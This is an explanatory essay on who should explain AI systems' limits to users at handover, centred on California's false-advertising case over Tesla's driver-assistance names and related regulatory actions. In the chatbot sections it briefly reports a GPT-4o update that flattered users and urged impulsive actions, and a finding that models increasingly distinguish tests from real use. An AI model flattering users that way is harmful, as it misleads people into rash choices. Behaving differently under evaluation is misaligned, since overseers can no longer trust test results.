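# Who explains AI capabilities and limits to users at the point of handover

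## How people learn what an AI system can and cannot do

Anyone who starts using an AI system needs some idea of what it does, where it fails and what they still have to do themselves. This applies whether the system is a car that steers itself on the motorway, a chatbot on a phone or a program their employer has bought. People get this idea from advertisements, the product's name, salespeople, manuals, set-up screens, app store pages, friends and their own use of the system. The companies involved differ in how much they know about the system and how they make money. People disagree about who should be responsible when a user ends up with the wrong idea.

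Much of the dispute concerns the handover, the moment an AI system, or an update that changes it, passes to the person who will use it. This can happen at a car dealership, on a phone, or in a garage overnight while new software installs. Research on driving uses a similar-sounding term, "takeover", for the moment a car returns control to its driver, which lasts seconds and may happen several times on one trip. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) studied takeovers in a simulator, where a spoken warning gave drivers ten seconds to resume driving.

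### Mental models and how they go wrong

A mental model is a user's working beliefs about what a system does, when it fails and what it needs from the user. The term comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe mental models as internal representations that people build through use, on top of what they already know and expect. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), instructions, explanations and experience all shape a mental model, and a good one covers the system's limits and lets the user predict its behaviour. A small mistake in the model can have serious consequences. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who mistakenly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list (the files that version-control software skips), and so may unintentionally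 send confidential data to an outside company.

Over-reliance means depending on a system in situations it cannot handle. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is a behavior, such as accepting a wrong answer, and not a feeling. People also rely on a system to save time or effort. The opposite error is needless distrust, where people ignore a system that is right or never use it. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse in 1997. Drivers provide examples of both. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed frequent users of three driver-assistance systems and reported its finding under the headline *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Other drivers never switch the features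 on, as *DEV* (2025) notes.

Users can err more often by distrusting an AI system than by trusting it too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering quiz questions with AI help. Players missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These figures don't transfer to driving, where misplaced trust can kill someone, but they suggest that an explanation containing only warnings can also fail, by discouraging people from using the system for what it does well.

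### Why Level 2 is the hard case

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard that sorts these systems into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, and at Level 5 the car can do all of it. At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial driving automation, it controls both, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it reaches the limit of those conditions. Levels 4 and 5 need no driver standing by, though Level 4 works only under set conditions. SAE's chart for the public, in SAE Update (2022), states that "You are driving" at every level up to Level 2, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands not steering.

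*Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) reports that cars on the market are mainly Level 2. It also questions whether the levels help drivers much, because control can shift during a trip while the car's label stays fixed. Two cars at the same level can also behave differently. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while those of General Motors and Tesla stop centring the car. A driver who has learned accurately how a Nissan behaves will therefore be wrong to expect the same of a Tesla.

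The deeper problem is that the car does most of the work while the driver stays responsible for all of it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) calls this a paradox, because drivers must stay constantly attentive with little to do, and people in that position grow less vigilant and react more slowly. The car can also fail without warning. In the study's simulator, it steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect, with no alarm, and only the driver could prevent the crash. The study was small, with 24 people from one university, and was mainly a trial of the method. The researchers told all the participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. Few car buyers get such a plain warning, and each uneventful journey afterwards gives them a little more reason to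 think the car doesn't need watching.

### One car, from advertisement to update

A buyer in California who wants a car with Level 2 assistance may first learn about it from an advertisement. The carmaker pays for the advertisement, knows more about the system than anyone else and profits if the advertisement works. SAE Update (2022) reported that carmakers usually present Level 2 as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves the monotony of driving. That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the driver's duty to watch the road every second.

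The maker also chooses the system's name, with the same knowledge and the same interest in a sale. Buyers continue to see the name after the advertisement, in the brochure, on the invoice and on the dashboard. IIHS observed that Nissan's name "ProPILOT Assist" suggests that the system helps the driver rather than replacing them, but other names may suggest that a system does more.

In the showroom, a salesperson takes over the job of explaining the system. Salespeople often earn commission, which rewards them for closing the deal rather than for explaining at length how the system can fail. What they know depends largely on what the maker has taught them. Ebnali and colleagues cite an investigation that found instruction at the point of sale very uneven. A maker that sells directly, as Tesla does, cuts out the dealer, but its own staff still want to make the sale.

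When a car is delivered in California, *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* requires the dealer or maker to give the buyer a distinct notice that names the semiautonomous driving feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations. This duty has been in force since January 2023, according to the California DMV's *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023). A maker that supplies dealers must send them recommended wording in advance, so the company that knows the system drafts the explanation and the business that has met the buyer passes it on. Neither has much left to gain from the sale by then, which may favour candour. But the buyer has already chosen the car, so the notice can hardly inform the purchase, though it can prepare them for the first drive.

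The owner's manual is the maker's fullest account of what a system can and cannot do, and it also gives the maker some legal protection. But it is a weak teaching tool. Ebnali and colleagues point out that manuals are long, that owners are unlikely to read them through, and that written rules alone do not build skill. The maker may also undermine its own manual. Fortune (2025) contrasted Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's vision of owners texting at the wheel while the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is on with the Model Y manual. In that manual, Tesla asks drivers not to use their phones even with Autopilot, its more basic system.

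The driver next sees a screen on first use. Tesla's text for FSD, as copied in *Version 2026.2.9.8* on the third-party site Tessie, includes the warning "Do not become complacent", followed immediately by which button to press to start. Tesla's incentive has shifted by this point, because FSD is a paid subscription and Tesla now earns from continued use. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has written to Tesla about its concern over a function that promoted FSD to drivers who might be drowsy. NHTSA found the function inconsistent with Tesla's own manuals and likely to encourage over-reliance.

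Drivers learn most of what they know about the system after handover. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, report that most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error. Owners in their focus groups also mentioned learning from family and friends. Drivers also learn from the car's reminders to pay attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study in which Volvo drivers ate or checked their phones while still satisfying the attention checks. The institute's president, David Harkey, attributed this to training, saying that drivers will just nudge the wheel every few seconds if that counts as paying attention.

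Finally, when the software changes, the maker writes the release notes itself, knowing what it altered and with no salesperson involved. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026) describes a Tesla update that renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" as "Navigate on Autosteer" without changing the feature's behaviour. The same update upgraded how FSD interprets camera images but kept the FSD name. A later release renamed Autopilot "Self-Driving" on the car's screen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Another, described in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7*, made driver monitoring more sensitive and began to display the driver's longest streak without an intervention, even though the driver's job is to intervene.

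### One chatbot, from store page to update

A person who installs a chatbot app meets no salesperson, has no delivery appointment and usually gets no manual. The store listing serves as both advertisement and showroom. The developer writes the description, while the company that runs the store sets the rules for ratings and labels and often takes a share of what the user later pays. That company handles a huge number of apps and has little reason to know how any one model behaves. An onboarding flow (the screens, videos, quizzes and prompts a user passes through before or during first use) takes the place of the delivery appointment. The developer writes this too, and has a motive to keep it short because each extra screen gives people another chance to give up.

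The way a maker describes a chatbot can affect what users think it can do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports that presenting chatbots as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. After that, users learn mostly from the conversation. They can ask the app what it is good at, but it will answer just as fluently whether or not it is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users confuse polish with reliability, that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty, and that a tool that attempts every task can seem competent at all of them.

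A single explanation of an AI system is hard to make suitable for every user, and unlike a salesperson, it can't respond when someone looks confused. OpenAI conceded the same difficulty in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computing background or heavy experience of chatbots treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord and came away with a general fear of AI.

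Updates need no action from the user. In late April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model's name also stayed the same, so anyone who had learned in March how far to trust the app's approval had no obvious way to find out that this knowledge was outdated by the end of April.

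### Why ordinary product labels are a poor guide

An AI system has no single limit that its maker can test and print on a label, as a ladder's maker can with its maximum load. Even an accurate description of what the system can do may be out of date by next year.

The limits of AI systems are irregular. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. Models have improved since, but they remain uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly four times, 16 answers in all, the average fell to 85.8%.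 The researchers had picked questions that at least one model got wrong, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates in daily use, but they do show that one success is weak evidence about the next attempt.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why a published average misleads users even when it is accurate. The tasks an AI can do are like a bridge on pylons, where each pylon is something the model knows and the planks sag in between. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the pylons stand at random (Gans models them as a Poisson process), the span a user lands on is on average twice as long as the average span. Doubling the number of pylons shortens every span, but the walker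 still spends just as much of the time on the longer ones. A walker who can see the pylons can use the short spans and refuse the rest, and a good explanation at handover would let users choose tasks in the same way. The argument assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. In practice, people may drift towards tasks that work, which would shrink the effect.

The maker may not know all of a system's limits either. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. "We can't predict every issue", it wrote afterwards. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. A company cannot disclose a limit it has not found, so this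 problem differs from that of a seller who hides a defect.

An accurate explanation can also become outdated when the system changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year under one name. An update that changes behaviour is in practice a new handover, because it leaves the user with a system that nobody has explained to them. The California Vehicle Code partly reflects this. It requires a new notice when an update adds a Level 2 feature, just as it does for a sale, but its wording does not cover an update that changes an existing feature. OpenAI has promised to go further with ChatGPT by explaining known limitations even when it announces incremental changes.

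### Five views of who should answer

Accounts of who is responsible for the accuracy of the explanation fall into five groups:

- The maker should answer, because it built the system, chose its name and knows most about it.
- The seller should answer, because it deals with the buyer directly and takes the money.
- The product should carry the explanation, through tutorials, quizzes and on-screen warnings that reach every user at the point of use.
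- The app store should answer, because it controls the page people see before they install anything and can turn away an app whose listing is false.
- The user should answer for ignoring a clear warning.

The choice between them depends largely on three questions of fact. If product names change what people believe and do, makers are responsible for more than the small print in their manuals suggests. If sellers do not know a system's limits, requiring them to explain those limits will achieve little until somebody trains them. And if people soon forget what they learned at handover, a delivery notice or an accepted warning gives anyone little protection, and someone has to keep explaining the system for as long as it is in use.

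## The maker as explainer: responsibility for names and claims

The argument for holding makers responsible begins with what they know. The company that builds an AI system has its test results, error logs and accident reports, while dealers and app stores depend largely on what the company tells them. Makers don't know everything, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o, but if anyone knows about a limit at handover, the maker very probably does.

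The maker also picks the name, and everyone who explains the system afterwards has to use it. A salesperson who wants to be honest about Tesla's FSD still has to call it Full Self-Driving, and so does a journalist warning readers about it. They end up saying something like "Full Self-Driving is not self-driving", which is accurate but leaves the listener to decide whether to believe the name or the correction.

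Makers also profit from a generous impression of their products. Tesla typically charges drivers $99 a month for FSD, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Investors also care how the company describes its cars. Fund manager Haris Khurshid said in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* that if regulators slow Tesla's autonomy claims, it directly affects how fast the company's "AI story" becomes revenue.

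An older idea from legal theory supports the same conclusion. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A maker can change a name with one decision, losing some goodwill and paying for new brochures. Teaching a million owners to disregard the name costs far more and may not work. This argument depends on names affecting what users believe, which surveys and experiments can test.

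### What Tesla advertised in California

California has tested this view most fully. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, and can suspend those licences for misleading advertising. In May 2018 two US consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked the DMV to act against Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot". They pointed out that the feature was only capable of Level 2 automation. They also argued that Tesla knew customers misunderstood it, because its chief executive had recognised that they often thought Autopilot safer than it was. The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) wrote again the following summer to complain that neither the DMV nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had acted, and that three more Americans had since died.

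The California DMV opened an investigation into Tesla in 2021 and brought formal charges in July 2022. Its *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla's dealer licence cites the company's website on five dates between 28 May 2021 and 12 July 2022. The DMV objected to the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence describing a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It also quoted a longer passage describing an entire journey, in which the owner would get in and name a destination, or say nothing and let the car work one out from their calendar. The car would handle city streets, complex intersections and motorways, drop the owner at the entrance and park itself.

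The DMV alleged that Tesla's labels and descriptions amounted to a claim that its cars would operate as autonomous vehicles, which they could not do when Tesla used them or when the DMV brought its charges.

Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the features then enabled "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that the advertisement was still misleading because the disclaimer contradicted the claims above it. A disclaimer can add a detail that a headline leaves out, such as a minimum speed or a need for clear lane markings. It is much harder to see how small print can reverse a headline, since a reader who believes the small print must conclude that the headline is false. Before the charges, Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on automated-vehicle law at the University of South Carolina, had called fine print a weak defence against an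 allegation of deceptive marketing, according to Stanford CIS's *DMV probing whether Tesla violates state regulations with self-driving claims*.

The DMV amended its charges in November 2023, the date it now gives for the case. Tesla formally answered within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes the company as saying it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval" of names it had used since 2014 and 2016. Tesla also claimed the charges violated its right to free speech.

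In June 2024 Tesla tried to have the case dismissed. Its lawyers argued that the word "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves one day, after software updates. They also relied on the company's many disclosures that drivers must supervise. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge hearing the case, refused to dismiss it. Cox ruled only that the DMV should have the chance to present its evidence, and did not yet decide whether the names were misleading.

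Cox heard that evidence from 21 to 25 July 2025. The Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025) reports that Tesla challenged the forum while the hearing was under way, arguing that the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution entitled it to a jury. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that Tesla's lawyer told the judge the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that its cars were not autonomous.

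### What a reasonable consumer would believe

In a proposed decision issued on 20 November 2025, Cox found both names misleading, based on what a reasonable consumer would probably believe after seeing them. The Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading* quotes Cox's conclusion that such a person would expect a car with Full Self-Driving Capability to travel safely "without a human driver's constant, undivided attention". Cox held that this belief was wrong technologically and legally.

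Under this test, the DMV only had to show that buyers would probably think they could let their attention wander now and then, which is already a dangerous mistake at Level 2. It did not have to show that they took a Tesla for a robotaxi or expected to sleep in the back seat.

Cox treated the two names differently, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, a detailed though openly hostile account of the ruling. Tesla had long defended "Autopilot" by comparing it with the autopilot of an aircraft, which does much of the flying while a pilot remains in charge. Cox found the word ambiguous rather than unambiguously false, but held the ambiguity against the company, placing it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of exploiting double meanings while keeping some deniability. Cox described "Full Self-Driving" as "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", and rejected Tesla's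 argument that no reasonable person would take it literally.

Tesla also argued that the sentence about trips with no action required described what it intended to build. Cox rejected this argument, pointing to the sentence's present tense. The marketing also suggested that only legal reasons prevented full autonomy, which would lead a reader to think the engineering was finished.

Tesla had relied on its warnings since at least 2024, but Cox still found both names misleading, so the judge cannot have thought the warnings were enough to correct them. The ruling leaves open whether a qualification inside the name could work. Tesla had by then replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Cox noted that the company had already changed its wording more than once and reasoned that changing it further would not be a great burden.

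### The order and what Tesla changed

Judge Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. Tesla called that remedy draconian. Cox answered that without it there was no reason to believe the company would stop. Cox also considered making Tesla repay customers but decided against it because the case had not established a measurable financial loss.

The DMV then reviewed the judge's proposal under California law and, on 16 December 2025, adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). If Tesla did not, the DMV would suspend its dealer licence for 30 days.

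That was still a serious threat, since Transport Topics reported that Tesla had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, around 15,000 a month and equivalent to about 11% of its worldwide deliveries. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, presented the delay as "one more chance" for the company.

In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. On 17 February the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company no longer used the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

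The outcome is a little odd. The judge was harsher about "Full Self-Driving" than about "Autopilot", which was merely ambiguous, yet "Full Self-Driving" could stay with one word added in brackets, while "Autopilot" had to be dropped. The DMV had argued in 2022 that a separate disclaimer could not cure the label. It evidently accepts that a qualifier attached to the label can, or at least that it does enough. This makes some sense because people see or hear the qualifier whenever the full name is used, including in conversations where nobody reads the small print. But people shorten names, and "Supervised" is the word they are most likely to leave out.

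The remedy also dealt with marketing, but makers use names elsewhere too. People who had bought a car under the old names learned nothing from a corrected website, and drivers still see the newer "Self-Driving" label on the car's screen on every trip.

The corrected marketing came almost five years after the first of the cited web pages and nearly eight years after the consumer groups' first letter. In that time Tesla repeatedly rewrote its software and sold cars to many people. The DMV's case shows that a regulator can hold a maker to account for a name, but by then most of the handovers that the name affected had already happened.

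### Tesla's challenge in court

Tesla sued to overturn the decision on 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that the company asked Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, calling it "deeply flawed". Tesla had already made the changes, so the suit is mainly about the finding that it was a false advertiser, which could hurt its reputation and help people who sue it privately.

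Tesla's first complaint is that the DMV never proved that anyone was confused. After the December order, the company said that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Its later lawsuit also challenges the DMV's evidence. According to Gear Crushers' *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*, no consumers testified, and the DMV called only one expert, who Tesla says was neither a marketing specialist nor a linguist. Tesla also says the DMV offered no evidence that the systems were unsafe.

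This is a fair criticism of how the DMV ran its case, but a weaker one of the result. The test is what a reasonable consumer would probably believe, so it doesn't require finding a particular customer who believed it, and an owner who misunderstands the system may not know there is anything to complain about. Cox did have some evidence about real people, including both the marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. According to Electrek, figures from a polling expert hired by Tesla showed that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek's reading is hostile, but if it is right, Tesla's own evidence undercuts its first complaint, since a name that confuses a third of buyers about when they must watch the road is a serious problem even if the other two thirds understand it.

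The second argument is that Tesla warns its customers. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla says its marketing and manuals state clearly and repeatedly that the systems are not autonomous, and that nobody can buy or use them without seeing those statements. Tesla does warn its drivers, often in plain language, but it also wrote the name. If the name and the warnings conflict, arguing that buyers should have believed the warnings amounts to saying they should have known which of Tesla's statements to ignore.

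Tesla has also called "self-driving" aspirational, as WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* notes. It has argued both that the phrase describes a future ability and that no reasonable person would take it literally. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because an aspiration only helps to sell a car if buyers take it seriously.

Tesla's third point is that the DMV knew about "Autopilot" from 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" from 2016 and let both names stand. The letters of 2018 and 2019 support this factual claim, since outsiders had asked the DMV to act and it did not do so for years. A company that has built a brand with its regulator's knowledge has some reason to feel ambushed by later enforcement. But the buyers whom the rule protects could not learn from the DMV's silence whether the names were accurate. The letters also put the problem on the public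 record, so Tesla could have reconsidered the names during the same years.

The free-speech argument is probably the most interesting one for other makers of AI. US law protects advertising less than political speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980) the Supreme Court held that misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection. But in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) it added that a state may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if there is a way to present it without deceiving people. The state may therefore forbid "Full Self-Driving" if the name is simply false. But Cox considered "Autopilot" only ambiguous, so Tesla can argue that the DMV should have demanded a clearer explanation next to the word instead of its removal. The DMV would reply that Tesla had explanations next to the word for years and that they failed.

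Tesla also says the process was unfair and breached the Fourteenth Amendment. The DMV brought the charges and then reviewed the judge's proposed decision, and Tesla complains that it was not kept informed while the agency had the judge's recommendations. A court could set the order aside on this ground without ruling on the names.

The DMV has promised to defend the judge's findings in court, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's self-driving delusions get a reality check*. No ruling on the suit had been reported by early December 2026.

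### Three ways to control a name

California used a general ban on misleading impressions. Such a ban can cover a name, a sentence, a video or their combined effect, and it can cover words that nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote the law. But the authority has to establish with evidence what the impression was, against a company that can afford to fight for years.

California's legislature has since made the task easier for cars with Section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, which forbids makers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. The section, which also contains the rule on delivery notices, took effect in 2023, after the advertisements in the Tesla case, so the DMV had to rely on older, more general provisions.

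Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face ‘self-driving’ marketing restrictions in Britain* describes upcoming British regulations on the use of eight terms, including "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving". Makers will be able to use them only for vehicles that the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves safely and legally. The government expects the rules to come into force on 7 January 2027.

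Under this approach, nobody has to prove that a consumer was confused. A company can check its brochure against the list before printing it, and an inspector can do the same afterwards. The Department for Transport also argues that overselling harms others besides the buyer. It believes that when makers of driver assistance use the terms of self-driving, people lose trust in both technologies. A company that has built a driverless car then has no distinct term for it.

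The list doesn't cover misleading claims that use other words. Tesla's 2021 sentence about trips with no action required uses none of the three listed words, yet it is arguably more misleading than the name. The British rules also apply only where a term describes the whole vehicle or its overall driving ability. That seems to leave room for established names such as "autonomous emergency braking", but lawyers can dispute where the limit falls. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses part of this problem by pairing the reserved terms with a broader offence of communications likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

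China has moved in a similar direction, though less formally. In April 2025 its industry ministry called in representatives of nearly 60 companies, a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The ministry told the companies not to exaggerate what their systems could do. Reuters reported that the ministry had barred terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements. Tesla changed the Chinese name of its own system that spring. It has defeated such complaints in some countries, but InsideEVs lists China among the places where it lost.

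European authorities have more leverage, because a maker there needs approval before it can put a system like FSD on the road. The Dutch regulator granted that approval in April 2026 for a version more restricted than the American one. It allowed the name but said publicly that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Tesla still needed other countries to agree.

Germany then objected to the system's name. TechRadar's *Germany has no problem with Tesla’s Full Self-Driving technology* reported on 8 October 2026 that the transport ministry wanted to legalise the system as quickly as possible, and was even willing to let it exceed speed limits by 10% to keep traffic flowing, but that the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the name "somewhat misleading". Within days the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" was on the company's European websites. By early November Tesla had agreed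 to make the change formally in Europe and the UK, according to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*.

According to the headline, Tesla was "forced" into this, while the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, said that Tesla had offered. Both may be true, since a company that wants permission to sell has good reason to offer what the authority is about to demand. Tesla's American website kept using "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

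Germany got a clearer name in weeks than California got in years, and it didn't have to prove that anyone was confused. That speed depended on Tesla wanting approval, and a country has much less leverage once it has approved a system. A bargain over approval also gives the public less than a judgment does, because no judge explains what was wrong with the old name and the next maker has no ruling to consult. An authority eager for a better name may also be less demanding about the technology.

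In the United States, NHTSA cannot easily use any of these three tools. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve them before sale, and its main power is over safety defects. It can still state its view publicly, as it did when it closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It wrote that the name suggests the driver isn't in control and may encourage people to trust the automation too much. It also observed that other carmakers generally chose more modest words, such as "assist".

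The following month NHTSA wrote to Tesla about its social media posts. Tesla had shared stories of people using FSD when they were in no state to supervise it, including a driver having a heart attack whom the car took to hospital. NHTSA thought that such posts conflicted with Tesla's instruction to stay in control, and asked the company to reconsider its communications. The name was only part of the problem. A maker also explains its product through its chief executive's interviews and the customer videos it chooses to repeat, and a list of reserved words would do little about those.

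### Claims about AI outside the car

Most AI products do not need regulatory approval and are not subject to a list of reserved words. Authorities in the United States have instead used general laws against deception, mostly to challenge claims about accuracy.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed either to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or to have an independent auditor support it. It also agreed to tell hospitals about the product's limitations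 and the harmful uses it knows of.

A hospital could hardly have checked the original claim. Suppose the figure refers to summaries, and staff review a batch of them and find no severe errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the number they reviewed. To support a rate under one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records without finding a severe error. Only the maker, with data from many hospitals, is likely to be able to do anything like that. Buyers therefore have to take a precise number on trust more than they do a name, because they have no common-sense way to doubt it.

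The FTC's case against Workado shows how a claim can mislead even if a product works well on some tasks. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general writing found it only 53% accurate, close to the result of guessing at random on an even mix of human and AI text. According to the FTC, the company had built the tool to classify academic writing, then sold it for blog posts and everything else. A final order in August 2025 barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. It also required the company to email affected customers about the case, so that existing users would learn they had trusted the detector too much. California did not require Tesla to notify customers this directly when it accepted the company's marketing changes.

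DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and may not claim that its product performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The case closely resembles the dispute over "Full Self-Driving", since both companies used a short phrase to promise that software could take over the work of a responsible human. The FTC concentrated on whether DoNotPay had any proof before making its claim, which is easier to establish than what customers believed.

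### Limits of the maker's responsibility

A rule that makers must have evidence for their claims works best on specific claims and is less effective when a maker says nothing. A maker that has never tested its system on a particular task can truthfully report that it knows of no problem there, and a strict rule may discourage it from looking. The Texas settlement partly addresses this by covering what Pieces should reasonably know as well as what it knows. Someone still has to judge what a company should have found out about a system that fails irregularly and whose next version is a few months away.

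A correct name also leaves most of a system's behaviour unexplained. "Tesla Assisted Driving" no longer suggests that the driver can look away, but an owner can't learn from it how the system behaves at roadworks, or that it may miss a motorcyclist. People need to know these things about the car they are about to drive, and they may want to ask questions.

The division of labour is simpler than usual in Tesla's case because the company sells its own cars. The DMV could threaten its dealer licence knowing that the penalty would fall on the company that had chosen the name. Most carmakers in the United States sell through independent dealers. Closing a dealer's showroom for 30 days over a name the carmaker chose would punish a business that had no say in it, but that dealer may be the only person who ever talks to the buyer about what the system can do.

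## The seller as explainer: duties of dealers and resellers

A carmaker writes the same manual for all buyers. A salesperson can find out that a particular buyer commutes through miles of roadworks, or wants the car for a parent who has never used cruise control, and can explain the limits that matter to that driver. The buyer can also ask questions. No manual or website can do the same, which is the best reason for making sellers responsible for the explanation.

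Sellers also earn money from the sale, and American law already makes them responsible for some of its consequences. Section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, applies when a seller knows what the buyer wants the goods for and knows the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. The seller then implicitly promises that the goods will suit that purpose. If a customer asks for a car that will let them answer email on the way to work, a dealer who recommends one with Level 2 assistance may have broken that promise, because the driver must still watch the road.

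In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about faulty brakes, the California Supreme Court held a dealer strictly liable alongside the maker. It reasoned that a retailer may be the only business an injured buyer can reach, and that it can press the maker for safer products. Liability might improve explanations in the same way, since a dealer held responsible for a misleading name would have a reason to complain to the maker. This assumes that salespeople know the product's limits, which studies of showrooms give some reason to doubt.

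### What California asks of dealers

California put part of this view into law with section 24011.5 of its Vehicle Code, which requires the delivery notice. *Senate Bill No. 1398* (California Legislature, 2022), introduced by state senator Lena Gonzalez, created the section. Legislators amended the bill several times that year, and many of the changes concerned who would be to blame if the buyer was told nothing.

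A dealer or maker must give the notice when it delivers a new car with a Level 2 feature, or supplies an update that adds one. The California Legislature's draft of 2 May 2022 required the notice to contain nothing else and not be combined with any other document. By 13 June the notice only had to be "distinct", a word the law doesn't define. A separate page among the finance and registration papers would probably qualify. The dealer doesn't have to say anything aloud, check that the buyer has understood or collect a signature. If the seller was chosen because a person can answer questions, the law requires very little of that person.

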